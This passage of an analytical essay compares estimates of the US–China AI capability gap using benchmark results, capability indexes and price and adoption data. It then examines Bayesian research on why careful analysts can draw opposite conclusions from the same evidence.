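| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
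| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

A held-out benchmark is a test whose questions nobody has published, so a model cannot have trained on them. The set had two, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

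V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It lost badly on the cyber test and on both held-out tests. Those three tests carry half the total weight, because CAISI weighted the five domains equally and the tests within each domain equally. ARC-AGI-2 is alone in its domain and counts for a fifth of the result, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. With these weights, Opus 4.6 averages 71 percent and V4 averages 63. On the six other tests alone, V4 is slightly ahead, 87.8 to 87.2. (CAISI's ability scores come from the full statistical model and a larger set of tests, so these averages only illustrate the effect.)

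A single ability score also can't represent such an uneven model well. GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 1.5 times V4's on SWE-Bench Verified, but 4.5 times as high on PortBench and 5.2 times on the cyber test. None is close to 12. Averaging explains part of the difference, because a test mixes tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither can, which pulls the overall ratio towards 1. But it doesn't explain why V4 stayed close on SWE-Bench Verified and fell far behind on PortBench.

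### Objections to the eight months

DeepSeek's own technical report suggests a much shorter lag. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. The two-month and eight-month estimates both describe the general ability of the same model in the same spring. The disagreement is over which tests are a good guide to that ability.

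One can object that CAISI's tests happened to be bad for V4. CAISI answered that it had committed to the whole set before seeing any results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. This is a good reply to the charge that CAISI picked tests because V4 failed them, but it doesn't show that ability should be defined as five equally weighted domains. A user who wants a model for mathematics homework has no reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight, and a national security agency might want to give it more.

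Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI has not released the questions. Any held-out test has this problem, since publishing the questions would let developers train on them. CAISI's cyber result for V4 is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest with its statistical model. CAISI did try to make sure it was running V4 properly, by using the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

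V4's low scores on held-out tests could mean that it had seen questions like the public ones in training, or that it is worse at the particular skills the held-out tests require. Software engineering is the only domain here with both kinds of test. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is held out. The wider gap could mean that V4's public score was inflated, but a harder test also separates strong models better. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the held-out one, close to V4's 74 and 44. If V4 had gained unusually from seeing public questions, its score should have dropped further than GPT-5.4 mini's did. The held-out results are therefore good evidence that V4 was weaker than Opus 4.6 at hard software work, but only slight evidence that its public scores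 were misleading.

An earlier Chinese model also had an uneven profile like V4's, though on different tests. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in four domains, with no abstract reasoning and no PortBench. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, 93 percent to 92, but solved only 40 percent of the Cybench hacking tasks, where GPT-5 solved 74. British and American testers also found Kimi K3 weak at hacking the following July.

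In its V4 evaluation, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which describes a fairly steady gap. It fitted a trend line to each country's best models but drew no conclusion about whether the lines were moving apart. Some press coverage still took the evaluation as evidence that China was losing ground, including The Decoder, whose headline was that China "is falling behind in the AI race".

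### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another common source for the lag in months is Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explained, it estimates each benchmark's difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50 percent) and slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). Benchmarks that separate models of similar strength therefore count for more, and no one has to choose weights by hand. CAISI's version has no slope, so it treats all tasks as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones.

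Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of its index was American, and the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The fourteen-month lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. On Arena, however, models from the two countries had traded places at the top several times since early 2025, according to the AI Index figures that China Daily quoted.

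With this method, the lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model arrives, then drops suddenly. An analyst who measures just before a Chinese release will get a longer lag than one who measures just after it, even if the two countries are improving at the same rate. Journalists mostly write about the gap when a strong Chinese model has just come out, which is when the lag is shortest.

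The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3 points, with a plausible range of 139.8 to 153.2. That range runs from below the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, to above the score of GPT-5.2, the flagship OpenAI released in December 2025.

More recent estimates of the lag are shorter. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch estimate that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. Epoch had found this lag to be very similar to that of Chinese models behind American ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Mozilla got 4.4 months from the time horizons published by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to scaling01, time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. At that rate, a lag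 of 4.4 months means that the best open models can handle tasks a little less than half as long as the best closed models can.

The gap also shrank in points, from about nine to about four and a half. In late 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. In July 2026 scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a plausible range of 153.9 to 158.2, against 160 for Claude Fable 5.

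### One model, several lags

scaling01 worked out K3's lag on two indexes at once. On Epoch's it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On the Artificial Analysis index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months. If the trends continue, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 and never do on Epoch's. A reader could therefore take a catch-up forecast and a lead forecast from the same blog post.

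scaling01 trusted Epoch's index more. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and it doesn't adjust for how difficult each test is. scaling01 thought it a fair measure of everyday usefulness and a poor one of general ability. This is a reasonable argument, but a company that wants a model for everyday programming could accept all of it and still prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

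The word "behind" also has two meanings. CAISI and Epoch measure the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the American frontier was where the Chinese frontier is now. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American frontier, so it requires a forecast. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, by March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of eleven months, while the best Chinese model's backward-looking lag was about five months. For Moonshot alone, the estimated date was 23 December 2026, a lag of about eight and a half months.

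In hacking, at least, Moonshot was earlier than that forecast, since its October model matched Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about general ability.

### Where 3 percent and nine months came from

China Daily took its October figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 6 percent by June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), reported the scores behind the latest figure, which come from LiveBench, a test that grades models' answers to questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or just under 3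 percent.

LiveBench, unlike Arena, has a real zero, since a model that gets everything wrong scores 0. Percentage comparisons are therefore meaningful, but they depend on whether one counts points earned or points lost. Anthropic's model lost 16.6 of 100 points and DeepSeek's lost 18.9, or 14 percent more. When the best models get most things right, counting successes makes them look closer than counting failures does. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, with five models within 2.3 points above it. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, himself warned that such rankings change.

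The 3 percent gap was a record low only in Bloomberg Intelligence's own series. Stanford had reported 2.7 percent in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was several times larger. China Daily printed both numbers in the same article. Comparing them suggests that the gap barely changed in seven months, while Bloomberg Intelligence's series showed it falling by four-fifths. The two numbers use different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how the gap changed.

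Ahmed's nine-month figure appears to come from DeepSeek. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that researchers at the company had estimated internally in October that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. The nine months was therefore a forecast for a bad case that had not happened.

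DeepSeek's researchers made this estimate of a three-to-six-month lag in the same month that Bloomberg Intelligence published its 3 percent gap on LiveBench, which was based on a DeepSeek model's score. They thought both figures were compatible with what they knew.

The November reports contained another forecast, which shows how release dates affect the lag. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing. The lag grows daily between releases, so its average is the lag on release day plus half the interval. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve would therefore add three months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before.

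### Turning points into months

A lag in months depends on how fast the leader is moving. If the American frontier improves at a steady rate,

lag in months = gap in points / American progress in points per month

In CAISI's evaluation, the American frontier rose about 460 points in eight months, or 57 points a month. If American and Chinese companies both doubled their speed, the gap would stay at 460 points but the lag would fall to four months. The table shows two more cases on the same scale.

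| Gap in points | American progress per month | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 57 | 8 months |
| 460 | 115 | 4 months |
| 690 | 115 | 6 months |
| 230 | 29 | 8 months |

Between the first and third rows, the gap in ability grows by half but the lag falls by two months. An analyst who thinks China is catching up could correctly cite the months, and one who emphasizes the American lead could correctly cite the points. In the last row, China has closed half the gap in ability, but the lag hasn't changed because American progress has slowed.

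UK AISI's estimate of the lag was shorter in 2026 than in 2025, which may be because Chinese models moved closer in ability, because American progress sped up, or both. The gap on Epoch's index halved, which suggests that at least part of the change came from Chinese models moving closer, though the halving rests on one preliminary score.

Which unit to use depends on the decision. A government trying to repair its computer networks before anyone can download a new hacking ability needs the lag in months, because that is how much time it has. A company choosing a model today needs the difference in ability, not the date when an American model was equally good. Neither unit can be used to answer the question that tilmanr and Schaeffer posed about a slowdown in the United States. A backward-looking lag of eight months would take eight months to close only if Chinese developers kept moving at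 the old American speed by themselves.

### Other meanings of "ahead"

These figures all measure how capable the best models are. People also use "ahead" for price, adoption, use in industry and the number of strong developers, where China often does better. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities.

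To compare prices, CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as DeepSeek's V4 Pro and didn't cost much more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. DeepSeek's list price per million tokens was lower than OpenAI's for output ($3.48 against $4.50) but higher for new input ($1.74 against $0.75). For input that the system had already processed and stored, DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price. The price advantage of open models is larger near the top of the market. Mozilla's September report found an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30 percent of the price, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

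Measured adoption depends heavily on the source of the data. On the marketplace OpenRouter, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion, according to China Daily. But OpenRouter doesn't count usage that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Good Chinese models are also not always widely used. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many Hugging Face downloads as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had at the same age.

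China clearly leads in industry, but only part of that lead is in AI. It installed more than 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 34,200 in the United States, according to the Stanford figures in Rogelberg. Many industrial robots only repeat a programmed movement, so the count reflects factory automation more than AI. Humanoid robots are a better indicator of AI. ciw.news reported that the Chinese company AgiBot had built about 10,000 of them, while American programmes were still running pilots, such as Figure AI's eleven months on a BMW production line in South Carolina.

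Comparisons of investment and research also depend on what is counted. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure excludes government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Chinese inventors received 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, but American patents receive more than half of AI patent citations.

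The number of strong developers may be the least familiar of these measures. Gul (2026) argued in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. The smartphone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Gul saw this breadth as a strength because China would stay in the competition even if one or two companies failed, and the next strong model could come from almost anywhere.

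The AI Index uses a different count and gets the opposite result, with 50 notable models for the United States in 2025 and 30 for China. Lea, whose 3 percent figure strongly supported the view that China is catching up, saw the large number of Chinese developers as a weakness. 观察者网 reported that more than 1,100 language models compete in the Chinese market, mostly for low-margin business. Lea thought the industry needed mergers and higher prices, and might not make a profit until 2030.

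## How different background assumptions can make opposite conclusions reasonable

Some analysts agree about what a Chinese model can do and still draw opposite conclusions about the American lead. This doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is reasoning badly, though many psychologists have thought so about similar cases, largely because of an experiment on the death penalty.

### The death penalty experiment

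*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports an experiment on 48 students with firm opinions on capital punishment, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. They saw each study's result first, then its method and what critics had said about it. The students rated the studies, and how much their views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

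Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favored their side as better done than the other, by 3.1 points. Opponents preferred theirs by 1.8 points. After reading both studies, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence seemed to have moved their views further apart. Ross and another psychologist, Anderson, later wrote that this was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence.

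Lord and colleagues accepted that it can be reasonable to distrust a study because it contradicts something you have good reason to believe, as people do with reports of miracle cures. They objected when the students then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had made them discount it.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but less common than its fame implies. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern, with changes two to three times as large. They noted that both groups in the original study moved in the same direction after seeing each bare result, and split only after reading the details and criticisms. Everyone in the original study also saw both sides and reported their own change, so it couldn't show how people would have answered without the evidence. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information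 Cause Backlash?* (2018), by the same two researchers, reports three large experiments, including one on gun control with 2,122 participants, in which people were randomly assigned the evidence they saw. People moved in the direction of the evidence if they moved at all. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) also found that mixed evidence seldom pushes people from moderate positions to extreme ones.

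Some of the apparent divergence after a Chinese release may therefore come from analysts restating their existing views more forcefully. But each study in these experiments clearly supported one side, while AI analysts disagree about which side a strong Chinese model supports.

### When two careful people can move apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can reason well from the same evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. In its simplest example, Smith and Jones have left an unfinished chess game in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob see the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. Neither has reasoned badly, though one of them is wrong about who is playing which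 color.

To find out when this can happen, they used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects how probable the second is. They assumed that two people agree on the diagram and on the probabilities attached to its arrows. The two people differ only in the probabilities they assign to the starting variables, those with no arrows leading into them.

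The simplest diagram has one arrow, from the hypothesis H to the data D. Two people may disagree about how probable H is, but they agree about how likely D is if H is true and if H is false. They therefore have the same likelihood ratio and must revise their beliefs about H in the same direction. The same proof works for a diagram of any size if every path from the starting variables to the data runs through H.

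Divergence becomes possible when a background variable V can affect the data by a path that avoids H, as the players' colors do in the chess game. If V is independent of H, then the probability of the data under the hypothesis is an average over the two possibilities for V:

P(D | H) = P(D | H, V) × P(V) + P(D | H, not V) × P(not V)

Two people who agree on every term except P(V) can get different averages, and therefore different likelihood ratios. One ratio may be above 1 while the other is below it.

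The rules that Jern and colleagues set allow seven ways to connect three variables. In three of them, people's beliefs can move in opposite directions, either apart or, if they start on opposite sides, towards each other. The other four make both impossible. This undermines a common view among psychologists that reasonable people may converge after seeing mixed evidence but never diverge.

They also simulated pairs of people with random probabilities, 20,000 pairs at a time. Between 4.8 and 11.7 percent of pairs diverged, depending on the network and on how the computer drew the probabilities. They counted any change larger than one in 100,000, so some of these divergences were tiny, and random probabilities may not resemble the ones in real disputes. The simulations still show that divergence doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers.

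The death penalty result can fit this pattern. Suppose Alice thinks it 80 percent likely that the death penalty deters crime, but only 20 percent likely that the experts believe this. Both she and Bob assume that a study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if they are wrong, because researchers' biases then favor the wrong answer. Two contradictory studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts doubt deterrence, this makes her more confident that it works, and her probability rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob has the opposite opinions on both questions, and his probability falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Nobody asked the students what they thought the experts believed, so Jern and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016)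 also argues that the result is consistent with unbiased reasoning.

### Do people reason this way?

Jern and colleagues then ran an experiment that let them control what people assumed. They told 417 people online about a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results.

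In one version, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest. The result for the rare disease was probably a mistake, so participants should have become more confident in the class they already favored. In another version, the tests pointed to the two diseases of intermediate frequency, and participants should have become less confident. In a control version, the results gave only the classes, so they should not have changed participants' confidence.

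Among participants reminded that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43 percent became more certain in the first version, compared with 22 percent in the control. In the second version, 63 percent became less certain, compared with 39 percent in the control. Without the reminder, the differences were in the same direction, but the most common response to the first version was to become less certain (40 percent), which was wrong.

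Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. In the version that should raise confidence, 45 percent of participants became more certain, against 31 percent in the control. But average certainty was hardly higher than in the control. A perfect reasoner who began at 65 percent would have reached 83 percent. A follow-up with 1,206 people had the same result. The participants' answers best fit a model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at once.

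People use background assumptions when they interpret evidence, but their views move apart less than those of perfect reasoners with the same assumptions would. If AI analysts are like these participants, a wide split after a single release would require very different assumptions or some other cause.

### A Chinese release, worked through

Suppose two analysts are considering whether the American lead is durable, and each has a background assumption about whether Chinese scores mostly reflect copying. The lead may be durable or not, and the scores may mostly reflect copying or not, which gives four possible cases. The analysts agree on how likely a Chinese company is to release a near-frontier model in a given half-year in each case. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

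| | Scores mostly copied (V) | Scores mostly earned (not V) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead durable (H) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lead not durable (not H) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The right-hand column is easier to defend. If Chinese developers earn their scores, near-frontier releases should be common when they are catching up and rare when they aren't. The left-hand column assumes that a copier needs a strong original. If Chinese companies are copying, they have something to copy as long as American companies keep producing better models, and they falter if American companies do.

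Analyst A thinks the lead is probably durable (0.7) and that the scores are very probably copied (0.9). Analyst B gives these 0.3 and 0.2. Both treat H and V as independent. When a near-frontier model comes out, A calculates:

P(D | H) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

P(D | not H) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44

For A, the likelihood ratio is 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, which raises the odds of a durable lead from 2.33 to 2.97 and the probability from 0.70 to 0.75. For B, the same two sums are 0.28 and 0.72, so the ratio is 0.39 and the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.14. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but A's odds were about 5 times B's before the release and are about 18 times B's after it.

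The direction of the change depends only on P(V), the probability of copying. The two sums are equal at P(V) = 0.75, so an analyst should take the release as evidence for the American lead if they think copying is more likely than that, and as evidence against it if they think copying is less likely.

If the analysts learned whether the scores were copied, they would revise their views in the same direction. The likelihood ratio for both would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 if the scores were copied and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 if they were earned.

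| Probability of a durable lead | Before the release | After it, copying uncertain | After it, copying proved | After it, copying ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Analyst B | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

They would still disagree, because their priors differ, but the release would no longer widen the gap between them. Evidence about copying would therefore be more useful to them than another benchmark score, especially to A, whose estimate could fall much further.

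The 0.4 is the least convincing number in the table. If the American lead is fading, Chinese developers presumably have strong engineers of their own as well as American outputs to copy, which should make a near-frontier release more likely. If the number were 0.6, a release should not change the mind of someone certain that the developers copied. If it were 0.7, even that person should become less confident in the lead.

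To treat a release as evidence for the American lead, A must therefore believe both that Chinese companies copied and that a good copy is more likely if the company being copied will stay ahead. The first belief alone can only explain the release away. The House chairmen's November report gave a reason to hold the first belief but didn't establish the second.

B's fall also depends on a debatable number. The 0.2 means that a country with a lasting disadvantage would rarely get near the frontier through its own work, but a country only a few months behind might do so often. If the 0.2 were 0.6, B would fall only to 0.26.

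Assumptions about things other than copying can also lead analysts to opposite conclusions. Amodei and Villasenor assumed different things about DeepSeek's chip supply when they drew opposite conclusions from its R1 model, so someone who disagreed with either of them could see which fact to check.

### Why more releases may not bring agreement

Enough releases might settle the question. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who watch the same growing record will almost surely converge in their forecasts of what comes next, provided they start out agreeing about which events have no chance of happening. This holds however much they disagree about the probabilities of other events.

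In the worked example, the analysts' views about the lead would also converge if the table's numbers were exactly right and nothing changed over time, because each of the four cases implies a different rate of release. If near-frontier models kept arriving in 80 percent of half-years, both analysts would eventually conclude that the scores were earned and the lead wasn't durable.

But Freeborn notes in *Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs* that beliefs may not merge if the evidence can't settle everything that people hold beliefs about. Changing one number in the table is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose copying works so well that near-frontier models arrive 80 percent of the time under a durable lead too. Both analysts will eventually be sure that the rate is 80 percent, and will make identical forecasts. But a durable lead with copying and a fading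 lead without it now both predict that rate. A's original odds between these two explanations were (0.7 × 0.9) to (0.3 × 0.1), or 21 to 1, and no number of releases can change them. A ends up 95 percent confident that the lead is durable, and B, by the same reasoning, 10 percent.

Freeborn also simulated this kind of lasting split. Forty simulated people began with random opinions about the weather and about whether a barometer was reliable or systematically wrong. After receiving 20 pieces of evidence that the barometer was reading low, they formed two groups, one believing that the pressure was low and the barometer good, the other that the pressure was high and the barometer bad. In the same way, the release moves A and B slightly further apart, raising the probability A assigns to copying from 0.90 to 0.93 and lowering B's from 0.20 to 0.16. This may partly explain why opinions about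 the American lead and about distillation so often go together.

The disagreement can last even if the two explanations predict somewhat different rates. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, 2016) shows that tiny doubts about how often evidence should appear under each hypothesis can leave people with very different beliefs even after unlimited data. Suppose near-frontier models arrive in 70 percent of half-years. No case in the original table predicts 70 percent, so at least one of its numbers must be a little off. A can say that the 0.6 for a durable lead with copying was too low, and B can say that the 0.8 for the opposite case was too high. Further releases will confirm the 70 percent more precisely but won't show which of them is right.

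### Comparing conclusions

A and B could also tell each other what they think. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Intuitively, if someone with your prior reasoned soundly to a different posterior, they must know something you don't.

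A and B don't meet these conditions. Their priors differ, and commentators on AI seldom publish a probability. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, adds that people would need common knowledge that they had all been rational, which analysts lack if they suspect each other of serving the chip industry or the Pentagon.

Different priors justify disagreement less than they appear to. If two analysts once held the same opinions and differ now only because they have read different things, they share a prior, and each should treat the other's view as a sign that the other has seen evidence they haven't. It would then be unreasonable for either to ignore the other completely.

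### What background assumptions cannot excuse

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect to become more confident on average. If they expected future evidence to raise their confidence, they would have reason to raise it now. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70 percent of the time. Your confidence that the coin is fair should fall from 50 percent to about 42 if the next toss is heads and rise to 62.5 if it is tails. Heads has a probability of 60 percent, so the average of the two results, weighted by probability, is exactly 50.

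The same holds for the worked example. Before the release, A thought it 52 percent likely that a near-frontier model would come out. If none had come out, A's confidence in the lead would have had to fall from 0.70 to 0.65, and B's would have had to rise from 0.30 to 0.52. A can still think a small rise in confidence is likely, as long as the less likely result would cause a larger fall. But by a formula in Dorst's paper, an analyst who is 90 percent sure of ending up at least 90 percent confident must already be at least 81 percent confident.

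If A counts a near-frontier release as evidence for the American lead, A has to count a missing one as evidence against it. A therefore has to count Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5, which American safeguards against distillation helped cause, as evidence against the lead, though many people would take it as good news for the lead. A has to do this even if the reason for the delay convinces A that the scores were copied, since the likelihood ratio for a missing release is then 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. A could avoid this by giving up the doubtful 0.4, but would then have to stop counting copied releases as evidence for the lead.

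*Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by Jern, Chang and Kemp, calls the worst version of this mistake inevitable belief reinforcement. Its example is a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red, whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. No prior or background assumption can justify this. To tell whether an analyst is reasoning like the gambler, we would need to know what they would have concluded if the release had not happened, and few analysts write this down in advance.

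### Can a predictable change of mind be rational?

Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, accepts this limit for standard Bayesians but argues that it shows the standard account is too narrow. People can often foresee how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford, and had no view on whether there is a real difference between statements true by definition and statements true because of facts. Most Oxford students thought there was and most Harvard students thought there wasn't, so he could predict how each choice would affect his view. An analyst of China choosing between a job at a chip company and a job with a congressional committee may be in much the same position.

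He attributes this to ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that leaves a reasonable person unsure how to respond. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Haley sees a string of letters that can be completed to make a word, such as P?A?ET, or one that can't. She has seven seconds to look for a word. If she thinks of "planet", she knows the string can be completed. If she thinks of nothing, she can't tell how much less confident she should be that there is a word, because she may be missing an obvious one.

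Suppose that she finds half of the words that exist. On the standard account, her confidence that there is a word should go to 1 if she finds one and to 1/3 if she doesn't, and the average stays at 1/2. But Haley may also be sensitive to whether the letters look like a word, without being sure of it. In Dorst's model, her confidence should therefore be 2/3 when there is a word that she missed, and 1/3 when there is none. The average becomes

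1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12

or about 0.58. Haley is never less accurate than the standard reasoner and is sometimes more accurate, yet she can foresee that her average confidence will rise.

He tested this with participants. One group saw completable letters when the coin landed heads, and ended up 57.7 percent confident in heads on average. The other saw them when it landed tails, and ended up at 36.3 percent. The groups diverged less in a comparison task with marbles from an urn, where the evidence could be weak but was not ambiguous. This shows that ambiguous evidence can push people apart in a predictable direction, but not that they were right to change their confidence.

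Dorst thinks the search for flaws in a study works the same way. A flaw is easy to interpret once you find it, but finding none leaves you unsure. People tend to look harder at evidence against their views, and they become better at finding its flaws. One analyst may therefore be good at noticing when test questions have leaked into a Chinese model's training, and another at noticing when an American company has chosen flattering benchmarks. Each search could make both analysts more accurate about the release in question, but a long series of searches could still move them in opposite and predictable directions.

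For that last step, he had to relax the standard of rationality. If you expect each new piece of evidence to improve your beliefs about everything, you can foresee small drifts in your views, but you can't confidently predict a large one. A large predictable drift is possible only under a weaker standard, which requires each step to improve your beliefs about the question you care about but lets you forget the details, as Haley forgets the letters and keeps her opinion. He suspects that the result would disappear if each step also had to improve your beliefs about which opinions are rational. A critic can reasonably say that this requirement matters most to someone who knows that their views are drifting.

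*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects the theory at an earlier step. It argues that Haley must have observed something, even if it was only a feeling that the letters looked like a word. She could have decided in advance how probable each such feeling would be with and without a word. She would then know how to update on each feeling, and the predictable drift would disappear. The essay concedes that nobody can work out so many probabilities, so real people will drift, but it treats the drift as a mistake to correct. Dorst replies that Haley can't always tell which feeling she has had. The two sides disagree partly about whether to judge rationality against a reasoner with perfect knowledge of its own mind.

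A commenter on the essay argued that someone could make a sure profit from Haley by buying a bet on heads for 50 cents and agreeing in advance to buy a bet on tails from her for 48 cents after her search. Together the bets would cost 98 cents and pay a dollar. This doesn't work as stated, because before the search Haley thinks a bet on tails is worth 50 cents and has no reason to agree to sell one for less. But the objection has some force in another form. If she sells a bet on tails after every search, at whatever price matches her new confidence, she receives about 42 cents on average in Dorst's model, while the bets pay out 50 cents on average. She can foresee this average loss of about 8 cents. Dorst's guarantee against such losses covers only bets with terms fixed in advance.

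Even if he is right, other people learn little from a predictable verdict. If an analyst would have concluded that the lead was safe whatever Moonshot released, that conclusion is no evidence about Moonshot. The specific flaws the analyst found are still useful. In Dorst's example, Haley and someone from the other group can reduce their disagreement by telling each other which words they found. Analysts could do the same with leaked test questions and rented data centers.

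## Interests and motivated reasoning

In Dorst's account, people's views diverge because they are good at finding different flaws. A less charitable explanation is that they want different answers. Many people who comment on Chinese AI stand to gain or lose from how others judge it, which is a reason to suspect motivated reasoning.

But an opinion can match an interest without motivated reasoning. A lobbyist may know the weak points of a case and argue it anyway, because that is the job. Selection can also produce a match, since organizations tend to hire and quote people who already hold the view they want. Dean Ball thought the United States was still ahead after R1, when he was at a university, and after K3, when he was at OpenAI. A reader who first saw his opinion in 2026 might attribute it to his employer, but he held much the same opinion before he joined.

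Readers can correct for advocacy by asking what the advocate left out, and for the selection of experts by looking for those who weren't quoted. Motivated reasoning is harder to correct for because the analyst sincerely believes the conclusion.

### What the experiments found

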